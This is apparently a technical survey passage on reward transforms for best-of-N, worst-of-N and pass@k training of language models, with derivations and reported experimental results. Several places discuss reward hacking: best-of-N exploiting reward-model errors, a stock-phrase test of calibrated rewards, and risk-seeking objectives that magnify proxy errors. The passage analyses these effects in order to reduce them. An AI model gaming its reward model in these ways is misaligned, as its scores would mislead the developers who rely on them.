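Different uses of a model call for different reward transforms. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning selects among outputs during training, but many systems also select among them when people use the model. A chatbot usually shows its user a single sample, while a coding tool might generate eight programs, score them and return the best one. Sometimes even the worst output has to be acceptable, because someone who wants dangerous instructions can repeat a request until one answer contains them.

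### Quantiles as rewards

Balashankar and colleagues build their transforms on the quantile reward described earlier, which is an output's rank among base-policy outputs for the same prompt. They call it the calibrated reward, written $F(x,y)$ below. To estimate it, they score $K=100$ base-policy outputs per prompt before training. During training, they count how many of those 100 scores are below each new output's score.

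The average of $F$ over a policy's outputs is the policy's win rate, the chance that one of its outputs scores higher than one from the base policy. If ties are rare, $F$ is uniform between 0 and 1 over the base policy's outputs for any prompt or reward model, so a formula derived for quantiles applies to every prompt.

The estimate reaches its maximum, $F=1$, when an output beats all 100 samples, so a still higher score doesn't increase it. This removes the incentive to pursue extreme scores, but it also hides real improvements beyond the base policy's best outputs.

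### What best-of-N does to the base policy

Best-of-N draws $N$ outputs from the base policy and returns the one with the highest score. As with max@k, the returned output has a quantile of at most $u$ with probability $u^N$. Differentiating gives a density of $Nu^{N-1}$, while the base policy's density is 1. Therefore

$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y)=N\,F(y)^{N-1}\,\pi_0(y).$$

With $N=4$, the very best outputs become four times as likely and median outputs half as likely. The chance of an output from the bottom tenth falls from 10% to 0.01%.

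The KL divergence from the base policy is the average of $\log(N F^{N-1})$ over the returned outputs. Their average $\log F$ is $-1/N$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This is 0.64 for $N=4$, 1.20 for $N=8$ and 3.17 for $N=64$. When outputs can tie or repeat, the true KL is lower. For the earlier outputs A, B and C, with base probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, best-of-4 gives probabilities of 0.063, 0.594 and 0.344, and the KL is 0.53.

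Since $N$ must be a whole number, it controls the KL divergence only coarsely. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a temperature for finer control. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues choose $N$ by estimating the value of each candidate from logged samples. Their cautious rule picks the $N$ with the highest lower confidence bound on the improvement over the base policy.

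The best-of-N policy is also the optimum for the utility $u=\log F$ under a KL penalty with weight $\gamma=1/(N-1)$. For any utility $u$, the optimum under this penalty is proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{u/\gamma}$, and the best-of-N density is proportional to $\pi_0\,F^{N-1}=\pi_0\,e^{(N-1)\log F}$. For $N=8$, the weight is about 0.14.

The utility $\log F$ equals the log-sigmoid of the centred reward when the base policy's rewards on a prompt follow a logistic distribution with unit scale. In that case $F=\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the reward minus its median.

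Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) showed in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that the optimum for $u=F$ has the highest win rate of any policy at a given KL, but best-of-N comes within one percentage point of it. At a KL of 0.64, the optimum wins 80.4% of the time and best-of-4 wins 80.0%. Their lower tails differ much more, since 0.47% of the optimum's outputs come from the bottom tenth, compared with only 0.01% of best-of-4's.

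These win rates treat the reward model's ranking as correct. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ remains optimal for win rate when the reward model ranks some pairs wrongly, though best-of-N still exploits the model's errors if $N$ is too large. They measure the reward model's error by how often it misranks pairs, because rescaling the scores changes their squared error but not which output best-of-N returns.

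### Is best-of-N risk seeking or risk averse?

The expected maximum of several samples is risk seeking, while $\log F$ is risk averse because it is concave. These don't conflict, because the expected maximum applies to a policy whose outputs will go through a further selection, while $\log F$ applies to the single output that the trained policy writes.

Suppose half of a policy's outputs are at quantile 0.1 and half at 0.9, for a mean of 0.5. Under $\log F$, the certainty equivalent is 0.3, because each user gets one output and half of the users get a bad one. If someone draws four outputs and keeps the best, the expected quantile is 0.85, because the bad outputs are usually discarded.

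Best-of-N sampling from the base policy looks risk-seeking because it applies the concave utility so strongly. As $N$ grows, $\gamma=1/(N-1)$ shrinks and nearly all the probability moves to the top outputs, as it would under any increasing utility with a small enough $\gamma$. The effect of the concavity is visible when policies are compared at equal KL, where best-of-4 has a much thinner lower tail. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) likewise note in *BOND* that $\log F$ encourages avoiding bad outputs more than producing excellent ones, and conjecture that this makes the reward harder to exploit.

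### Distilling best-of-N into one sample

Best-of-N multiplies the compute needed for every answer by $N$. If the deployed model will generate only one sample per answer, the developer can train it to imitate the best-of-N distribution. Fine-tuning on the winning samples, as RAFT does, targets that distribution, but Gui and colleagues found that it barely improved on the base policy.

BoNBoN also learns from the worst of the $N$ samples. It trains the policy so that the log-odds of the best sample against the worst rise, on average, by the amount that best-of-N implies, $(N-1)\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{N-1}\right)$, which is 18.15 for $N=8$. Because $N$ fixes this target, there is no KL coefficient to tune. In tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogue and summarization, DPO and a related method, IPO, could nearly double the average response length, while BoNBoN changed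 it far less at similar win rates. The same reward model ranked the training samples and judged the results, so the experiment measures how efficiently each method raises that model's score and doesn't test whether people prefer the outputs.

In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) optimize a closely related objective with PPO. An estimate of $\log F$ from a few base-policy samples is biased downwards, and it is minus infinity if the output beats none of them. With 16 samples, this happens 19% of the time for an output at the 10th percentile.

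BOND's practical version avoids this problem by comparing each output with only two samples. The output gets a reward of $-\log 16$ if it scores below both, and zero otherwise. On average this reward is $-2.77\,(1-F)^2$, a concave curve that matches $\log F$ at the median. The two samples come from a slowly updated copy of the policy, so the improvements compound, just as taking the best of two best-of-2 outputs amounts to best-of-4. Sessa and colleagues report that Google used this method to train its Gemma 1.1 models. They also report a better trade-off between reward and KL than with REINFORCE, though they scored outputs in that comparison with the training reward.

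Quantiles can also simplify training. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses the fact that $F$ is uniform to compute the optimal policy's normalizing constant exactly, as $Z=\gamma(e^{1/\gamma}-1)$. Each scored output then has a known target probability, so the policy can learn from single outputs instead of pairs. At $\gamma=0.1$, the best outputs are ten times as likely under the target policy as under the base policy, and median outputs are one fifteenth as likely. On LeetCode programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average pass rate rose from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO. The constant can also be computed for other transforms of $F$, so the approach isn't limited to single-sample use.

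### InfAlign's transforms for best-of-N and worst-of-N

If selection will happen at deployment, imitating best-of-N during training is no longer ideal. Balashankar and colleagues, who first posted InfAlign in December 2024, maximize

$$W_N(\pi\succ\pi_0)-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $W_N$ is the probability that the best of $N$ outputs from the trained policy outscores the best of $N$ from the base policy. The penalty applies to the policy before selection, because people may also use the same model in other ways.

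Let $P(u)$ be the fraction of the trained policy's outputs with a quantile of at most $u$. The win rate is then $1-N\int_0^1 P(v)^N v^{N-1}\,dv$. Adding a little probability at quantile $u$ raises $P(v)$ for every $v\ge u$. Differentiating gives the transform that training should use:

$$\Phi(u)=-N^2\int_u^1 P(v)^{N-1}\,v^{N-1}\,dv.$$

The transform's slope is $N^2P(u)^{N-1}u^{N-1}$. A slight improvement to an output changes the outcome only if the policy's other $N-1$ outputs all score lower and the best base-policy output has nearly the same score. Both conditions are unlikely for a poor output, so the slope rises from zero at the bottom to $N^2$ at the top. The transform is therefore convex in the quantile, which makes it risk seeking.

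With $N=1$, the slope is 1 everywhere and the transform is $F$ itself, up to a constant, which is why the identity maximizes the ordinary win rate. For best-of-4, the identity overweights improvements to outputs that selection will discard. The logarithm overweights them even more, because it is steepest at the lowest values.

For worst-of-N, the objective compares the lowest-scoring output from each policy, and the slope becomes $N^2(1-P(u))^{N-1}(1-u)^{N-1}$. Improving an output matters only if the policy's other outputs all score higher, so the transform is steep for bad outputs and nearly flat for good ones.

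$\Phi$ depends on the trained policy, which depends on $\Phi$, so Balashankar and colleagues update each in turn until both stop changing. Because base-policy quantiles are always uniform, they can do this calculation with numbers between 0 and 1, without running a language model. They found that the exponentials $e^{10F}$ for best-of-4 and $-e^{-10F}$ for worst-of-4 work almost as well as these fixed-point transforms. For $N=2$, a coefficient of 5 in the exponent is enough. These are exponential utilities with $\beta=\pm10$ or $\pm5$, applied to quantiles instead of raw rewards.

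The table shows win rates from their formulas for four utilities, with $\gamma$ chosen so that each optimum has the same KL as best-of-4, 0.64. Win rates are percentages, and the base policy would score 50 in every column.

| Utility | γ | One sample | Best of 4 | Worst of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.20 | 80.4 | 82.6 | 92.1 |
| log F | 0.33 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 95.3 |
| exp(10F) | 6,400 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 70.5 |
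| −exp(−10F) | 0.0052 | 77.3 | 72.4 | 97.0 |

Choosing $e^{10F}$ instead of $F$ gains 7 points if someone will pick the best of four outputs. It loses 6 points if users see one sample and 22 if an attacker picks the worst. A developer who doesn't know how people will use the model should therefore prefer $F$ or $\log F$.

The values of $\gamma$ differ so much because $e^{10F}$ can be as large as 22,026, while $F$ is at most 1. The exponential also magnifies errors in the estimated quantiles. With 100 base-policy samples, the standard error at the 95th percentile is about 0.022. An error of that size changes $e^{10F}$ by roughly a quarter.

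With verifier rewards, transforming the quantile $F$ changes how heavily training weights each prompt. If the base policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, correct answers have $F=1-p/2$ and wrong ones have $F=(1-p)/2$. The gap between them is always one half, so training on $F$ weights prompts equally at the start. Under $e^{10F}$, the utility gap between correct and wrong answers is about 55 times as large at a 10% success rate as at 90%, so hard prompts dominate. Under $\log F$, the utility gap is about three times as large at 90% as at 10%.

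### Results on dialogue and summarization

Balashankar and colleagues used PPO to train PaLM 2 models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on summaries of Reddit posts. They compared their method with PPO on the raw reward, IPO, BoNBoN and BOND. To judge the outputs, they used a larger PaLM 2 reward model whose judgments matched human preferences about 77% of the time.

| Task | Deployment | Utility | Gain over the best competing method |
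|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Best of 4 | exp(10F) | up to 3% |
| Summarization | Best of 4 | exp(10F) | up to 8% |
| Harmlessness | Worst of 4 | −exp(−10F) | up to 5% |

These are the largest reported gains, so typical gains are probably smaller. For single samples, the untransformed quantile beat the competing methods on both Anthropic tasks and roughly matched them on summarization. Estimating the quantiles took about 29% of total training time.

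The developer doesn't need to know $N$ exactly. On helpfulness, $e^{5F}$ and $e^{10F}$ both beat the competing methods at $N=2$, 4 and 32. Exponential transforms also helped when the system sampled until an output passed the base policy's 85th percentile, up to 32 attempts.

Balashankar and colleagues also claim that calibration reduces reward hacking, but their experiment is hard to interpret. They added a stock phrase to the preferred responses when training reward models, then tested the models on pairs where the rejected response contained it. The calibrated reward model was more accurate than the uncalibrated one. But exact quantiles rank the outputs for a prompt in the same order as the raw scores, so calibration alone cannot change which of two responses scores higher. The improvement must come from how they estimated or fitted the calibrated scores.

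## Training for sets of attempts: pass@k and max@k

InfAlign prepares a model for best-of-N selection by transforming the reward of each output separately. A trainer can also score a set of attempts directly, by sampling $k$ outputs for a prompt and giving the whole set the reward of its best member. Averaged over sets and prompts, this score is max@k:

$$\text{max@}k=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_k\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,\max_i r(x,y_i).$$

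With 0/1 rewards, the best member scores 1 unless all $k$ attempts fail, so max@k becomes

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_x\big[1-(1-p(x))^k\big],$$

where $p(x)$ is the policy's success rate on the prompt. Pass@1 is the ordinary average success rate. Pass@k began as a test score for code generation, where a system can write several programs and run the tests on each. Several groups have since turned it into a training objective.

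### Which prompts pass@k favours

The chain rule gives the gradient for one prompt:

$$\nabla\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]=k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p.$$

The prompt weight is therefore $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. An attempt affects the outcome only if the other $k-1$ attempts all fail, which has probability $(1-p)^{k-1}$. The factor of $k$ appears because this is true of each of the $k$ attempts.

The table compares this weight with those of three objectives from earlier sections:

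| Objective | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass@8 | 3.83 | 0.06 | under 0.00001 |
| Exponential utility, β = 4 | 2.11 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Average log success rate | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

As with pass@2 earlier, the objective is concave in $p$, so it gives the most weight to the prompts on which the policy does worst, even though only the best sample in each set counts.

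Pass@8 differs from the other two concave objectives mainly in how little weight it gives easy prompts. A prompt that the policy solves 10% of the time gets about 8 times the weight of one it solves 90% of the time under the exponential utility behind RS-GRPO, 9 times under the log objective, and nearly 5 million times under pass@8. Under pass@8, any prompt that the policy solves more than 26% of the time gets less weight than it would in ordinary training.

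Pass@8 gives nearly equal weight to all very hard prompts. As the success rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, its weight rises only from 7.5 to 7.9, while the log objective's weight rises from 100 to 1,000.

### Graded rewards

With graded rewards, max@k also changes which outputs training favours on a single prompt. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, express the gradient in terms of each output's expected improvement over $k-1$ other samples:

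$$\nabla\,\text{max@}k=k\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[s(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big],\qquad s(y)=\mathbb{E}\big(r(y)-M_{k-1}\big)^+,$$

where $M_{k-1}$ is the highest reward among the other samples. An output that never beats the others has $s(y)=0$.

The earlier outputs A, B and C have rewards −2, 1 and 3 and base probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. These are their advantages at the start of training, after subtracting the mean:

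| Objective | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | −1.70 | 1.30 | 3.30 |
| max@2 | −1.86 | 1.14 | 4.74 |
| max@8 | −0.86 | −0.67 | 6.98 |

Under max@8, training discourages B almost as strongly as A, although B's reward is well above the mean. Another B rarely raises the maximum, because a set of eight probably already contains C, and if it doesn't, it usually contains several other Bs.

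### When the objective produces varied answers

If the reward is known and the policy is unrestricted, an objective for sets of attempts need not reward variety within the set. Repeating the same best answer $k$ times gives the highest possible max@k, and if several answers tie for best, any mixture of them does equally well.

Pass@k can still preserve variety for longer during training. Nishimori and colleagues point out that the curve $1-(1-p)^k$ always peaks at $p=1$ but is flatter near the peak for larger $k$, so training slows before the policy settles on one answer.

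Variety improves the objective itself when the reward is uncertain. Suppose only one of two strategies solves a problem, and each is equally likely to be the right one. A policy that always uses the same strategy has a pass@2 of 0.50, because the second attempt repeats the first. A policy that picks a strategy at random each time fails only if both attempts use the wrong one, which has probability 0.25, so its pass@2 is 0.75. Both policies have a pass@1 of 0.50. Trying each strategy once would always succeed, but independent sampling can't guarantee one of each.

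Koyamada and colleagues proposed training on the best of several attempts under uncertain rewards in a 2022 preprint, an earlier version of the 2026 paper. The main example has one option that is right with probability 0.75 and another that is right otherwise. With a single attempt, the best policy always picks the first option. For pass@2, the best policy picks it 75% of the time, which raises pass@2 from 0.75 to 0.81 but lowers pass@1 from 0.75 to 0.63. For pass@5, the best policy picks it only 57% of the time. Variety therefore reduces single-attempt accuracy when one strategy is more promising than the other.

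This uncertainty can arise in mathematics and programming even though a verifier's reward for a given answer is normally fixed, because a model may be unable to tell which strategy a problem needs. If half of the training problems need one strategy and half need another, always using the first gives a success rate of 100% on one half and 0% on the other, while mixing them equally gives 50% on both. The gain from mixing then comes from the same aversion to uneven success that produces the prompt weights. This gain disappears once the model learns to tell the two kinds of problem apart.

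Training for max@k can also lead the policy to choose an option that is worse on average because its reward is uncertain. In another example by Nishimori and colleagues, a safe option always gives a reward of 2, and a risky one gives 1 on average. If the risky option gives 10 with probability 0.1, the best policy for max@2 picks it 31% of the time. If its largest possible reward is 2 or less, the best policy never picks it. Adding an entropy bonus to the ordinary objective doesn't make the policy favor uncertain rewards, because the resulting policy depends only on the mean rewards.

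Nishimori and colleagues extended the method to non-integer values of $k$ and tested it on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. It worked best with $k$ at about 1.2 to 1.4, where it beat PPO with an entropy bonus. Agents in those games can explore and revisit similar situations many times, so the best $k$ for language models may be quite different.

### How far training goes under a KL penalty

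*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives the optimum for pass@k with a KL penalty and 0/1 rewards. It has the same exponential form as for ordinary expected reward, but with an effective KL coefficient that differs by prompt:

$$\gamma_{\text{eff}}(x)=\frac{\gamma}{k\,(1-p^*(x))^{k-1}},$$

where $p^*(x)$ is the success rate at the optimum. The denominator is the prompt weight. As the success rate rises, the weight shrinks and the penalty becomes relatively stronger, until it stops further improvement.

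With $\gamma=0.1$, ordinary training raises a success rate from 10% to 99.96%. Pass@8 training stops at 42%, because at that rate at least one of eight attempts already succeeds 98.6% of the time. For a prompt that starts at 50%, pass@8 training stops at 56%, while ordinary training reaches over 99.9%.

Even on a single prompt, where pass@1 and pass@8 always rise together, a policy trained for pass@8 can end with a much lower pass@1 than ordinary training achieves. This may only mean that pass@8 training stopped improving performance on the prompt earlier, but that would not explain a pass@1 below the starting model's.

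### Which samples get credit

Tang and colleagues estimate the gradient from exactly $k$ samples per prompt, giving each sample an advantage equal to the maximum reward of the set minus the maximum without that sample. Only the best sample can have a nonzero advantage, which equals the gap between the best and second-best rewards. With 0/1 rewards, a prompt therefore contributes to training only if exactly one of its $k$ attempts succeeds. For $k=8$, this happens 38% of the time at a success rate of 10%, but only 3% of the time at 50% and 7% at 1%.

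They also test a version that subtracts the average advantage, so that failed attempts get negative advantages. This reduces noise but changes the objective to the average maximum over sets with one sample left out, which is in effect max@(k−1).

A trainer can make better use of its samples by drawing more than $k$ and considering every subset of size $k$. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, do this in a method called PKPO. For measuring pass@k, they use a standard formula that follows from the same idea. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, the unbiased estimate is

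$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

the fraction of subsets that contain at least one correct answer. With one correct answer in 16, this gives a pass@8 of 0.50. Putting the observed success rate of 1/16 into $1-(1-p)^8$ would give only 0.40. Walder and Karkhanis also show that no unbiased estimate exists when $n<k$.

For training, PKPO averages Tang and colleagues' advantage over all subsets that contain a given sample. A correct answer gets credit in the subsets where every other answer is wrong, and wrong answers get zero.

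The PKPO gradient is unbiased, but its advantages are never negative. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that this makes the estimate noisier than necessary. Their method, MaxPO, computes a sample's advantage from subsets of size $k$, as the average maximum over those that include the sample minus the average maximum over those that exclude it. These advantages always sum to zero within a group, and the gradient remains unbiased.

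The table shows the advantages for $k=8$ and groups of 16, leaving out a constant factor that both methods share:

| Correct answers in 16 | PKPO, correct | PKPO, wrong | MaxPO, correct | MaxPO, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.067 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 | −0.067 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.077 | −0.026 |
| 8 | 0.0012 | 0 | 0.00016 | −0.00016 |
| 10 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under both methods, a correct answer has far more influence when it is the only one than when there are several. When at least 10 of the 16 answers are correct, every subset of eight contains at least two correct answers, so no single answer changes whether the subset contains one.

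A developer who adds MaxPO to a GRPO pipeline should leave out the division by the group's standard deviation. With 0/1 rewards, this division would cancel most of the effect of $k$, just as it would cancel the effect of $\beta$ in RS-GRPO.

Takashiro and colleagues compared MaxPO with PKPO on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training for $k=2$. By the end of training on Llama, gradient variance was 77.4% lower with MaxPO. This measure is rough because they inferred it from the Adam optimizer's running averages, but they calculated it the same way for both methods. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 was higher with MaxPO than with PKPO, by 5.2% on Qwen and 2.4% on Llama. GRPO was competitive when the evaluation allowed only a few attempts.

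Better estimators can't remove all the difficulty. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that, in general, learning for max@k is $k$ times more demanding than ordinary reinforcement learning. Much of the standard theory doesn't apply, because the expected maximum isn't linear in the output probabilities.

### Results on mathematics and code

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B with 16 samples per problem. For mathematics, they used the training and test problems of the MATH benchmark. For code, they trained on the MBPP problems, with the fraction of unit tests passed as a graded reward, and tested on HumanEval. These are the results in per cent, averaged over three runs:

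| Model and task | pass@1, trained at k = 1 | pass@1, trained at k = 8 | pass@16, trained at k = 1 | pass@16, trained at k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, MATH | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma2-9B, code | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B, code | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |

On MATH, training for pass@8 lowered pass@1 by 1.5 to 2.5 points and raised pass@16 by 5 to 6 points. Pass@1 fell in all four comparisons, by two to three times the standard error. The gains in pass@16 are more certain because they are at least four times their standard errors.

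Some smaller differences in these results are less reliable. For any fixed policy, going from two attempts to four can raise the score by at most twice as much as going from one to two. But for Llama on code, trained at $k=1$, the second attempt added 0.07 points and the next two added 1.77. The scores for different numbers of attempts may have come from separate samples or checkpoints, in which case noise could produce this pattern.

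Tang and colleagues found a larger trade-off with Llama 3.1 70B on competitive programming problems. On the CodeContests test set, switching from ordinary policy-gradient training to pass@8 training lowered pass@1 from 26.2% to 20.6%, but raised pass@10 from 35.1% to 41.7% and pass@100 from 39.8% to 51.8%. On the hard problems of TACO, a second programming benchmark, pass@1 fell only slightly, from 8.1% to 7.8%, while pass@100 rose from 11.8% to 18.0%.

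These runs weren't matched on KL divergence from the base policy. Tang and colleagues observed that pass@k updates are sparser, so the policy moves less in the same number of steps. When they used PPO, the ordinary run ended much further from the base policy than the pass@k runs. Some of the difference in pass@100 may come from the ordinary run's extra movement, which tends to reduce the variety of samples.

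The benefit also depends on how hard the problems are. On MATH, the 70B model's pass@4 on the training problems was already around 90%, and pass@4 training had no clear advantage. Most sets of four contained more than one correct answer, so they gave no signal. On HARP, a harder set of mathematics problems, pass@4 training clearly improved pass@4.

### Prompt interference

On any single prompt, the pass@k gradient is the pass@1 gradient multiplied by a weight that is never negative, so a small step that raises one metric can't lower the other on that prompt. Yet training for pass@k can push average pass@1 below its starting value. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) attribute this to prompts sharing parameters. Two prompts interfere negatively when a small update that raises the success rate on one lowers it on the other.

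Suppose a model solves an easy prompt 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, and that lowering some parameter slightly changes these rates to 87% and 11%. Average pass@1 falls from 50% to 49%, so ordinary training would raise the parameter. But average pass@8 rises from 78.5% to 80.3%, so pass@8 training would lower it. Eight attempts almost always solve the easy prompt at either rate, so the gain on the hard prompt outweighs the loss on the easy one.

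To state the condition generally, let $J_k$ be average pass@k and define each prompt's agreement with ordinary training as

$$a(x)=\langle\nabla p(x),\nabla J_1\rangle.$$

A negative value means that improving this prompt tends to lower average pass@1. The inner product of the two gradients is then

$$\langle\nabla J_k,\nabla J_1\rangle=\mathbb{E}_x[w_k(x)\,a(x)]=\mathbb{E}_x[w_k(x)]\,\|\nabla J_1\|^2+\mathrm{Cov}\big(w_k(x),a(x)\big),$$

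with $w_k(x)=k(1-p(x))^{k-1}$. When this is negative, a small enough step along the pass@k gradient raises pass@k and lowers pass@1.

The plain average of $a(x)$ is $\|\nabla J_1\|^2$, which is never negative, so the two objectives can conflict only if the weights favour prompts with negative agreement. Hard prompts don't create a conflict if improving them also helps the other prompts, or at least doesn't harm them.

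Raising $k$ makes a conflict more likely when the interfering prompts are harder than the others. In the two-prompt example, the hard prompt has $9^{k-1}$ times the weight of the easy one. The easy prompt responds three times as strongly to the parameter, so the gradients conflict once $9^{k-1}$ exceeds 3, which happens at $k=2$. If the two success rates were closer together, a conflict would require a larger $k$.

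Barakat and colleagues looked for this pattern in two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They sampled 2,000 MATH problems, kept only very easy and very hard ones, and calculated gradients for the final hidden layer. For the Llama model, with 464 easy and 86 hard prompts, the average agreement was 0.0028 with equal weights and −0.0011 with pass@k weights. For the Qwen model, with 627 easy and 29 hard prompts, the average agreement fell from 0.030 with equal weights to −0.274 with pass@k weights.

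These measurements show that a conflict can occur in real models, but they provide little evidence of how often it does. Removing the prompts of medium difficulty makes the differences in weight extreme. The hardest prompts in the sample had more than $10^{28}$ times the weight of the easiest, so the result for Qwen depends on at most 29 problems. The gradient of one layer may also differ from the whole model's.

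A full training experiment gives stronger evidence. Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 five times, each time on 2,000 MATH problems. They updated only small added matrices (LoRA adapters) and left the original weights fixed. At each checkpoint, they drew 32 answers to each of 500 held-out problems and measured the cosine between the two gradients, which is negative when they conflict:

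| Training step | pass@1 (%) | pass@8 (%) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1 | 83.8 | 0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8 | 84.5 | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2 | 85.0 | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5 | 85.0 | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7 | 85.5 | −0.25 |

Pass@8 rose by 1.65 points and pass@1 fell by 2.40, each with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.5 points. Because pass@1 fell below its starting value, slower improvement can't explain the loss. The cosine also turned negative early and stayed negative as pass@1 fell, which fits the theory. However, the result comes from only one small model, and other causes, such as overfitting to the 2,000 training problems, could have contributed to the decline.

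The results of Walder and Karkhanis and of Tang and colleagues are harder to attribute to one cause. Both studies compare pass@k training with ordinary training, so interference and early stopping on easy prompts could both have lowered pass@1. A developer can separate the two by comparing success rates on initially easy prompts before and after training, because interference lowers those rates while early stopping leaves them roughly unchanged.

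### When pass@1 improves too

The trade-off isn't universal. Walder and Karkhanis also trained on the easy public subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, where ordinary training of these models stalled. They used 80% of the puzzles for training and the rest for testing:

| Model | Training | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | k = 1 | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| Gemma2-9B | k = 8 | 26.7 | 44.5 |
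| Llama3.1-8B | k = 1 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | k = 8 | 29.7 | 43.1 |

Gemma solved 84% of the training puzzles at least once during pass@8 training, compared with 12% during ordinary training. Under the interference theory, both metrics can rise if skills learned on hard puzzles help with the others.

Walder and Karkhanis attribute the improvement to better exploration, but the prompt weights alone don't explain why ordinary training stalled. When every puzzle's success rate $p$ is close to zero, pass@8 is approximately $8p$, so its gradient is eight times the ordinary one, a factor that many optimizers largely cancel. The weights should matter only once the model solves some puzzles regularly, because pass@8 then gives the others relatively more weight.

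The baseline may also have contributed. The ordinary run subtracted the mean of the other samples, so it discouraged failed attempts, while PKPO gave them an advantage of zero. This difference can't be the whole explanation either, because the version with $k=16$ also gave failed attempts an advantage of zero and reached a pass@1 of only 6% on Gemma.

### Annealing and choosing k

Since PKPO works for any $k$ up to the number of samples, the developer can change $k$ during training. Walder and Karkhanis trained with $k=8$ for 1,500 steps and then switched to $k=1$. The final model matched ordinary training on pass@1 and beat it on pass@k for every larger $k$ they tested. The first phase spreads success over more problems, and the second restores equal prompt weights, so performance on easy problems can recover. RS-GRPO gained nothing from a similar switch, but at $\beta=2$ it had never given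 easy prompts too little weight.

If the deployed system will make $k$ attempts and check them all, training for that $k$ is a sensible default. On MATH with Gemma, pass@2 was highest after training for $k=2$, at 28.6%, compared with 25.4% for $k=1$ and 26.8% for $k=8$. Pass@4 and pass@8 were also highest after training for $k=4$ and $k=8$, respectively.

The exception is when $k$ is close to the number of samples per prompt. With 16 samples, training Gemma for $k=8$ gave a pass@16 of 48.4%, while training for $k=16$ gave 44.8%. With $k=16$ there is one subset to average over, so the gradient estimate is much noisier. A developer with 16 samples per prompt might therefore try $k=8$ first, even if the system will make more than 8 attempts.

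If users will often see only one answer, a smaller $k$ or a switch back to $k=1$ is safer. Barakat and colleagues suggest checking whether improving performance on the low-success prompts would lower average pass@1, and limiting those prompts' weights if it would. The verifier's accuracy on those prompts also needs checking, because a wrong answer it accepts there gets the same large credit as a rare correct one.

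## How risk seeking magnifies reward errors

A reward model's scores are at least slightly wrong for nearly every output, so training that favours high scores also favours outputs whose scores are too high. A risk-seeking objective makes this worse because it gives the highest scores extra weight.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to be picked when its value has been overestimated.

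If three options are equally good and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 too high. The optimizer's curse weakens gradually as the options' true values move further apart. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. With a spacing of 1, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, but its estimate is still 0.54 too high on average. With a spacing of 2, these figures are 92% and 0.21.

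*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post about the same effect, stresses that the decision may be sound even though the forecast is too optimistic. That is true when all the errors have the same spread. But when some options have much larger errors than others, a poor option can outrank a good one just because its estimate is less reliable. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which in simple cases moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and moves unreliable estimates further.

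### Normally distributed errors

Write an output's proxy reward as $r=q+e$, where $q$ is its true quality and $e$ is the reward model's error. Suppose that $q$ and $e$ are independent and normal over the base policy's outputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected quality of an output with score $r$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid r]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}\,r=\frac r2.$$

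Best-of-4 sampling returns outputs with a mean proxy reward of 1.46 and a mean true quality of 0.73. Best-of-16 sampling raises these means to 2.50 and 1.25. Selecting directly on true quality would have given a mean true quality of 1.03 with 4 samples and 1.77 with 16.

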